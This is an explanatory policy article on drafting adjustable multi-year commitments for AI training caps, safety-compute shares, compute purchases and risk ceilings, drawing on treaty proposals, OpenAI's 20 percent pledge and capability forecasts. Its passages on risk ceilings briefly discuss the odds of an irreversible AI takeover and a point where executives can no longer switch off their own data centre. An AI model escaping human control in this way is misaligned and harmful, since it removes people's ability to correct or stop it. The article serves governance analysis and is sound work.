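# Adjustable multi-year commitments on AI compute and safety spending

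## What these commitments are and why they need revising

A multi-year AI commitment is a public, contractual or legal promise, lasting more than a year, about how much computing power an organisation will use, buy or reserve for making AI systems safer. Companies make these promises to suppliers and the public, and governments write them into statutes and treaties. Whoever makes the commitment must set a number before knowing how capable AI will be when that number applies, often relying on a forecast that the forecasters may revise within the year. An adjustable commitment also states how the number may change.

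Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, and it takes more operations than any other step in development. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Promises tend to be about compute because outsiders can check it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out that large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide and easy to count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

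### Three kinds of commitment

The simplest kind of commitment is a limit on training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

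Another kind of commitment sets a minimum for safety spending or safety compute, meaning computing capacity for research that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the US government require leading AI companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the results. The share would start at around 5 percent and rise to perhaps 25 percent once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to safety research.

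Another kind of commitment is a multi-year purchase of computing capacity. Unlike the limit and the minimum above, which are proposals, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon's cloud business is a signed contract. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion through April 2036. If it uses less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

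### One stock of chips, three uses

An AI lab uses its compute to serve customers, develop stronger models (capability research) and make those models safer (safety research). All three run on the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the constraint as x + s + i = 1, where x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. If s rises by ten percentage points, x and i together must fall by ten. Gan's model starts from an assumed split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

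Actual splits can differ. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. The company runs its compute as a single shared resource, and customers want more than it can supply. Moving a chip to safety research therefore immediately reduces sales or slows frontier progress. The two losses differ in size. In Gan's model, halving the capability share slows research to about 71 percent of its former pace, because the pace rises only with the square root of compute.

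Because the stock of compute is growing, a fixed percentage of it is a growing amount. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a 5 percent minimum requires twice as much compute after six months and 64 times as much after three years. Anyone who signs a three-year minimum is therefore guessing how fast compute will grow, even if the commitment doesn't mention growth.

The three kinds of commitment also affect one another. Purchases determine how much compute a lab has, a safety minimum constrains how the lab divides it, and a training limit caps the size of any single training run. A lab that accepts a strict training limit after signing a ten-year purchase must still pay for the compute. It can use the spare capacity to sell inference, if there is enough customer demand.

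### What goes wrong with fixed promises and with loose ones

If the maker of a commitment can change it at will, the commitment doesn't bind them, and other people can't plan around it. Forbidding changes would solve this, but the commitment would then be only as good as the forecast it was based on.

A commitment to a fixed compute limit can become useless over time. Algorithms and training data keep improving, so training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and a limit that prevents dangerous systems now may permit them later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their own threshold, and their draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms and allows the numbers to be changed.

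A failed forecast can also make a promise harmful, or at least far more burdensome than intended. Suppose a company promises to keep its hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, below 1 percent. If safety research proves productive, the company can keep that promise with a short delay. If the research proves weak, the same ceiling can require years of delay, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows in a model. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe would say the ceiling was then working as intended. But a company or legislature that agreed to it expecting a few months' delay would be under heavy pressure to drop it altogether, which would remove the protection it provided.

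### Time inconsistency

Forecast errors are one reason to revise a commitment, but letting the promiser change the terms whenever new information arrives fails because the plan that was best beforehand stops being best once others have acted. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and announces that it will build no dams. People know that once the houses stand, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the government then builds the dams.

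Suppose a lab promises in January to spend 15 percent of its compute on safety research for three years. Researchers leave other jobs to start long projects that depend on that compute, a smaller rival decides it can match the figure, and legislators shelve a bill that would have required it. In the second year the rival catches up. Cutting safety to 5 percent now looks like the lab's best choice. The freed compute would help it regain the lead, and it would keep most of the promise's benefits because the researchers have already moved and the bill has been shelved. But the researchers, the rival and the legislators can all foresee this in January, so they hold back and the lab gains little from promising.

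Let S be the value of the whole outcome, x₁ what others do in the first year, and π₂ the lab's decision in the second. When the lab chooses π₂, it treats x₁ as settled. But x₁ depended on what others expected π₂ to be, so the lab leaves out the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the effect of x₁ on S. Choosing afresh each year gives the best result only when this product is zero, either because nobody looked ahead or because what others did in the first year didn't affect S.

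This result does not require bad faith. Kydland and Prescott get it with a policymaker who is well informed, wants the right thing and considers the whole future at every step. As Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes it, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause if it thought its models unsafe followed a similar pattern. Anthropic defended the decision partly by pointing to what rivals do.

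A promise need not be rigid. It is undermined when its maker is free to decide again after others have relied on it, but it can respond to a great deal of new information without that freedom. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) distinguishes a rule that prescribes the same action in all circumstances from one that prescribes different actions in different circumstances, all chosen in advance. "No flood relief" and "relief of at most 10 percent of the property's value before the flood" are both rules, and under either one people know beforehand what they will get.

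For monetary and fiscal policy, Kydland and Prescott suggested making changes that weren't written down in advance slow and difficult "in all but emergency situations", for instance by having new rules take effect only after two years. In Gan's scenario for AI, progress from fully automated software engineering to systems that outdo top human experts takes 18 months at full speed, which is less than that two-year delay. An AI commitment therefore needs some terms that act faster.

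### The tools of adjustment

A review clause specifies when the parties will reconsider a commitment, on what evidence, who decides and what may change. It should also set a default outcome that applies if the review ends without a decision. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body may change the training limit at once when inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council, at first just the United States and China, approves it. Either country can therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval.

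Margin is room to depart from the planned amount without reopening the commitment. It covers ordinary variation, such as a late chip delivery or a training run that takes longer than planned.

A trigger is a measured value or event that changes the terms without waiting for the next review. Buol and Vaughan give the example of a bank regulator who must act whenever a bank's capital falls below 5 percent of its assets. If the regulator could choose to wait, bankers would expect leniency and let their capital run down.

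An escape clause allows a temporary departure from a commitment under stated conditions, after which the original terms apply again. Trade treaties have long contained them. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* presents a model in which governments can temporarily break their obligations when they face unexpected political pressure, if they accept a penalty agreed beforehand. In the model, agreements with such a clause are easier to reach and last longer. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, written for government budgets, recommends limiting the clause to events outside the government's control, defining those events in numbers where possible, and departing from the rule no more than the event requires.

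Here is how the lab's 15 percent promise might look with all four in it. The figures are purely illustrative.

- **Margin:** in any one quarter the safety share may fall up to three points below the minimum, if the lab makes up the shortfall in the next quarter.
- **Trigger:** if the lab's best internal model gains more than 10 points in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI models, the minimum rises to 20 percent from the following quarter.
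- **Review clause:** every December an outside panel examines the lab's compute records and test results, and may set the minimum anywhere from 10 to 25 percent. If the panel reaches no decision, the minimum stays where it is.
- **Escape clause:** if an accident or natural disaster disables more than a third of the lab's chips, the safety share may drop to 8 percent for one quarter. The lab must announce this within a week and pay back double the shortfall over the next year.

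In the first quarter a training run overruns and safety gets 13 percent. The lab makes up the shortfall by giving it 17 percent in the second quarter, without anyone having to meet. In August a new model gains 12 points, so the minimum rises to 20 percent in October. By December the panel finds that the safety teams cannot yet use that much well, and lowers the minimum to 18 percent. The following spring a fire disables 40 percent of the chips, and the lab gives safety 8 percent for a quarter. This is ten points below the minimum, and the lab must make up twice the shortfall, or twenty points. If its stock of chips stays the same size, it must add five points in each of the next four quarters, which brings safety's share to 23 percent.

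That autumn, while the lab is still making up its earlier shortfall, a rival catches up. The lab wants to drop to 10 percent immediately, but none of the terms allow it. The margin allows a reduction of only three points for one quarter, the trigger can only raise the minimum, and the escape clause covers only accidents and disasters. The lab has to wait until December and persuade the panel, and if the panel can't agree, the commitment stays at 18 percent.

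The escape clause deliberately leaves out rivals' progress, but a drafter could reasonably include it. A rival's progress is outside the lab's control and can be expressed as a score, so it would pass the first two of the IMF's tests. The clause could, for example, set a lower minimum that applies once a competitor passes a stated score. The promise would be weaker but still honest, because researchers and legislators would know in January what they could count on.

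### Two errors

A commitment can fail by loosening when it should hold. For example, a lab might cut safety research because a rival has caught up, even though it made its promise for exactly that situation. A commitment can also fail by staying fixed when it should change. This can leave it too strict, as when a training limit blocks harmless research, or too lax, as when a limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP while algorithms improve.

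Most drafting choices reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Wide margins and generous escape clauses make a lab less likely to be held to a bad number but more likely to abandon a good one. Better measurement is about the only thing that reduces both errors, because it helps a panel judge whether a forecast has failed or is merely inconvenient.

The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, which differs a lot between the three kinds of commitment. Raising a training limit wrongly could permit a model that does irreversible damage, while keeping it too strict until the next review delays useful AI by some months. With a chip purchase, the harm from both errors is mostly financial but falls on different parties. The buyer pays for idle capacity if the contract holds when it should change, and the supplier is left with a data centre it built for one customer if the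 contract gives way too easily. A minimum for safety compute falls somewhere between these cases, because a cut can lose research time that later spending can't recover, while an excessive minimum takes chips from customers for work that the safety teams may not be ready to do.

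## Choosing what to fix: an amount, a share, a growth rate or a level of risk

Drafters usually choose to fix an absolute amount of compute, a share of compute or spending, a growth rate, or a level of risk. Their choice determines what can still vary if the capability forecast is wrong. If they fix the size of the largest training run, the capability of the resulting model can vary, whereas if they fix the level of risk, the development dates can.

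### Absolute amounts

An absolute commitment sets a number of FLOP, chips or dollars that stays the same until someone changes it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the training caps in four treaty proposals from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Two of the four also limit speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s).

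| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Bans computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no threshold | no limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2022, and that the leading models trained in 2024 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶. The chips planned for a single site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 could support a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷. A ban at 10²⁴ would have ruled out GPT-4, which used about twenty times that much, while a ban at 10²⁷ would have allowed all of these models and stopped only a full-scale run at Abilene. The paper also estimates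 that frontier training systems have been growing about 3.55-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes about five and a half years.

The speed limits can restrict a training run before the training caps do. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues sets a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, and a one-year run could reach only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher and would allow a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

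A training cap fixes the size of the largest legal run, but the capability of that run rises as algorithms improve. A committee can lower the cap, but a lower cap is harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is recognisable. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features on the outside. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hundred of them at full speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. Real training runs are perhaps two or three times slower, so a hidden container could break the strictest cap in about a year, though it would need centuries to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

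### Shares

A share fixes how an organisation divides its compute or money, and the amounts grow or shrink with the total. Its meaning depends on the base, which is the quantity the percentage applies to, and on the date when the base is measured.

Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. This is a share of research spending, so it excludes compute that serves customers. In Gan's assumed split, capability and safety research together take 55 percent of compute, so a third of research compute is about 18 percent of the whole. At Anthropic, where customers took at most 27 percent of compute, that third could be as much as 24 percent of the whole. A company could also meet a budget target by hiring researchers without giving them many chips.

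The AI Futures Project defines its percentages as shares of a company's total compute. It suggests using at least 70 percent to serve outside customers, in addition to the 25 percent minimum for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Raising the customer minimum to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

Each minimum needs a rule to stop companies from counting capability research towards it. A company could have an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, which would turn "customer" compute into capability research. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. For the safety minimum, auditors would mostly check that the research is published, because the line between safety and capability research is often unclear even to the people doing the work. A company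 that did capability research on this compute would pay for all of it and share the results with its rivals. But if researchers have to publish the code and algorithms they use, they may avoid using the company's best ones in safety experiments, and so learn less about the models that matter. The proposal tries to limit this by letting companies withhold some code with an auditor's approval.

Even with honest accounting, capabilities may advance more than a 5 percent share of compute for capability research suggests, because safety research can advance them too. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

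A constant share also puts most of the delay too early, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Under the formula in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab that cuts its capability share from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches 18 months of development to 30. About 6.5 of the 12 extra months are added to the first six months of the original schedule, another 3.4 to the next six, and only about 2 to the last six, when the models are most dangerous. The delay shrinks because compute keeps growing, so even a small share late in the period supports a lot of research.

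### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote a share of resources to safety. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It described the team as its main bet and expected other teams to contribute.

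By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never got anything close to 20 percent. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and another said it had been there from the start. All the sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and the article gives no exact figure for the compute the team received.

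One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Without a schedule, the team could not show in any particular quarter that the company had broken its commitment.

The promise then changed as people repeated it. In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked in Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to safety research, leaving out the words "secured to date". OpenAI answered that it would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) quotes Altman's subsequent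 post that the company would give at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. Without "secured to date", the promise sounded much bigger than it was, and counting all safety work made it easier to keep, since ordinary testing of current products could now qualify.

### The arithmetic of the base

Twenty percent of the compute secured by July 2023 is an absolute amount, although it sounds like a share. The table shows that amount as a percentage of the company's current stock if compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, or every year.

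| Years after the promise | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.31% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 1.25% |

The missing schedule makes this worse. On the generous reading, safety research gets a fifth of the opening stock for the full four years. If compute doubles every six months, the company's stock grows 256-fold over that time, and the whole stock could then do all four years of promised work in about 27 hours. With yearly doubling, it would need about 18 days. A company could therefore give safety research almost nothing for most of the period and still keep the promise just before the deadline. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading it still has time. But research that people needed in 2024 is worth less in 2027, and the researchers who would have done it have left.

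"Secured" is ambiguous as well. It might mean only chips already running, or also chips the company has ordered but won't receive for years. The second reading gives a bigger base, perhaps several times bigger for a company that has just signed a large contract.

Updating the base once a year fixes only part of the problem. If compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of the stock on 1 January is 5 percent of the stock by the end of December. With quarterly updates, the share falls no lower than about 14 percent. Counting what the company actually used is simpler, for example: "In each calendar quarter, at least 20 percent of the computing work done on all chips that the company owns or rents will be safety research." Computing work means chip-hours weighted by each chip's speed, because otherwise the company could meet the 20 percent share by giving its safety researchers the oldest chips.

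Sometimes an absolute amount is the better promise. A research group planning a three-year project may prefer a guaranteed 10,000 chips to a percentage of an unknown total, particularly if the company might shrink. A drafter can combine the two by promising a fixed number of chips or a share of current use, whichever is larger.

### Growth rates

A commitment can also fix how fast compute grows. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed limiting growth in training compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so compute could grow by a factor of 10⁰·² (about 58 percent) a year, doubling roughly every 18 months. Nardo based the proposal on the Paris climate agreement's 2°C target and wanted a single number that countries, companies and individuals could all recognise and measure themselves against.

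A growth limit fixes the rate of growth, and the level depends on where growth starts. A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year allows a millionfold increase over thirty years, but it is severe in the short run. If training runs had grown at this rate after GPT-4, the largest in 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the Abilene chips could support.

The starting point matters as much for a growth limit as the base does for a share. Starting from the leading models of 2024 instead of GPT-4 in 2022 allows training runs about six times as large in every later year, which equals almost four years of permitted growth. Companies that expect a growth limit also have a reason to train a very large model just before it takes effect.

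The other difficulty is that a lab may accumulate chips faster than the limit allows it to use them for training. Suppose its stock of chips quadruples each year while the largest permitted training run grows by 58 percent. The ratio of chips to permitted training compute then multiplies by about 2.5 each year and by about 100 over five years. People who study AI call this a compute overhang. The lab can jump ahead very quickly if it breaks the limit or the limit ends. A limit that grew slightly faster than the chip stock would avoid the overhang, but it would barely slow anyone down.

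### Levels of risk

All three options so far use compute as a stand-in for risk. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly once assessors are ready. Each leading company would have to keep its risk below a ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Several independent assessors, with as much access as an employee, would estimate the risk for an upcoming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

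One percent a month is a high level of risk. The proposal itself contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures in aircraft. The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and careful regulation reduces this to about 40 percent. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent chance is about 1 percent per company per month. But pacing is meant to lengthen that period, and if three companies each ran at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 59 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a second limit on the total, and Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard.

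A risk ceiling is attractive because a company can meet it in the cheapest way available. It might use a less efficient but safer design, monitor its models more closely, or withdraw one that has misbehaved, and it need not slow down when its models are demonstrably safe. If the company had instead committed a share of its compute to safety, none of this would count toward the commitment.

A commitment to a fixed level of risk depends on assessors' estimates, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Assessors also have to agree on what they are estimating. They might count a takeover from the point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion people have died, when no government could act on the finding. Companies will press assessors for low estimates. A government could press for high ones against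 a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute share that applies equally to everyone.

Some recent proposals use capability as a compromise, because it is easier to measure than risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls for capability thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Such a score is hard to dispute, but two models with the same score could pose very different dangers if their safeguards differ.

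Other proposals fix a waiting time. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months before using new models for any AI research and development. A waiting time has the advantage of tightening by itself when progress is faster than expected, because the more models improve in nine months, the more developers lose by working with an old one. It also moves more of the delay to the late, dangerous stage. Whether that helps depends on what people do with the time. The AI Futures Project expects more capable models to make safety research more productive, but Gan points out that if the research achieves nothing, the delay only means living longer with the most dangerous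 models.

### Fixing dates or fixing risk

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a regulator wants a factory to pollute less but doesn't know what that will cost. If the regulator sets a tax of $100 a tonne, the factory will cut every tonne that costs less than $100 to cut. This fixes the cost of the last tonne but not the quantity, which might be 15 tonnes if cutting is cheap and 5 if it is expensive. If the regulator instead orders a cut of 10 tonnes, the quantity is fixed but the last tonne might cost $50 or $150.

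Weitzman showed that the better choice between a tax and a fixed quantity depends on how steeply costs and harms rise. In the simplest case the tax's expected advantage is σ²(C″ − D″) / 2C″², where σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the cost. C″ is how much the cost of cutting one more tonne rises with each tonne already cut, and D″ is how much the harm from one more tonne rises with each tonne already emitted. The total amount of harm does not appear in the formula. If harm rises steeply past some point, D″ is large and the regulator should fix the quantity. If every tonne does about the same harm, D″ is near zero and the tax is better.

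Gan applies this contrast to AI. In the model, the speed of capability research depends on how much compute it gets and how capable current models are, but not on safety knowledge. If a rule fixes compute shares, development dates are therefore the same whether safety research succeeds or fails, while the risk of catastrophe varies. Under a risk ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay below the limit, so risk is capped and the delay varies. In Gan's scenario, the fixed shares delay development by 12 months in every case. The ceiling delays it by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

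The parallel with pollution is loose, because a tax fixes the cost of the last tonne while a compute share fixes the whole delay. Nobody can therefore settle the choice for AI by putting numbers into Weitzman's formula, but his reasoning still helps identify where missing a target would do disproportionate harm. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. On that view, the third month of delay does little harm but the thirteenth could lose the lead, which is a reason to fix dates. Someone who expects China to slow down too, or who thinks losing the lead matters much less than losing control of AI, will see no such jump in harm and should prefer to fix risk.

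The size of a possible catastrophe is a reason to set a strict limit, but not a reason to prefer a risk ceiling to a compute rule. A strict compute rule may be safer in practice than a strict risk ceiling if assessors are easy to mislead. The main reason to prefer a risk ceiling is that bad news about safety research changes what it permits, whereas a compute rule stays the same until someone revises it. A drafter can try to promise both a maximum risk and a maximum delay, but both promises can hold only if safety research turns out to be productive enough.

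The last table covers the four options and splits absolute amounts into caps and minimums because they fail differently. "Early" means that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than forecast, and "late" means that they arrive later.

| What the commitment fixes | Best use | If capabilities arrive early | If capabilities arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Stopping any single run above a known size | Models below the cap are already dangerous | The cap blocks harmless models |
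| A minimum amount of safety compute | Giving researchers a supply they can plan around | The amount is too small for the work that has become urgent | Chips may sit idle if researchers have no suitable models to study |
| A share of current compute | Keeping safety work in step with a growing company | The split stays the same when safety needs more, and most of the delay has come too soon | Customers or capability research give up compute before the danger justifies it |
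| A growth rate | Giving a whole industry a predictable path | The next permitted increase goes ahead anyway | Unused training capacity builds up and makes a breach more tempting |
| A ceiling on risk | Limiting danger directly, where assessors are competent and independent | Development may stop for longer than companies or governments will tolerate | The ceiling rarely binds, and the main cost is the assessment itself |

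## Estimating how wrong the capability forecast could be

Nobody knows whether dangerous capabilities will arrive earlier or later than forecast. A drafter can still estimate how large the error might be, because some forecasters publish their predicted dates, revise them in public and let others score them.

### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has left the most detailed record. In April 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and several colleagues published "AI 2027". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised it as a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The title refers to the year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds, was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed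 since AI 2027*, newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the revision look bigger than it was.

The group now forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

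| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030, about 2½ years later | January 2035, about 3½ years later |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, down from late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, down from about the end of 2028 | 2027, down from about 2030 |

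The April 2026 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Kokotajlo's forecast was roughly the same in April 2025, so within nineteen months it moved two and a half years later and then back again.

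The biggest revisions in both directions came from changed estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before fully automating it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because its estimates of the speed-up before that point were smaller. The November revision followed evidence that the speed-up was already large. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

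### Time horizons and the ECI

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore means the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a person four hours, however long the model itself runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80 percent horizon, which METR reads off the same curve, is always much shorter and is more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate without checking.

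In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Over three years, it would grow 512-fold at the faster rate and 256-fold at the slower one. There are also few long tasks on which to test strong models. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, so a few extra successes can change a strong model's score a lot. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

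The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI fits one equation, expected score = σ(α(C − D)), to the results of many models. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody ran both on the same tests. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences in points matter. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points.

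### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

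The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that METR chose the right analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A 1.1-times speedup is hardly any change, while a lab improving 2.9 times as fast makes almost three years of ordinary progress in one.

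Outsiders can't determine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The acceleration is also hard to see from released models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged trend.

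Estimates of individual productivity vary even more. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But METR's controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI tools, which are now old, made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part in a repeat of the trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured benefit downwards.

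A simple model from the August update shows how much this affects the date. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today. In the model, u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until u reaches the level of an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's estimates of a five-month doubling time and a final level of 20, the wait in months is 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)). The table applies this formula to four estimates of u, counting from August 2026.

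| Coding speed-up today | Where the estimate comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | Low end of METR's later trial | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2× | High end of METR's later trial | Spring 2029 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's own estimate | May 2028 |
| 4× | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Disagreement about the present therefore shifts the date by more than two and a half years, even if everyone agrees about the trend.

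### Where other forecasters stand

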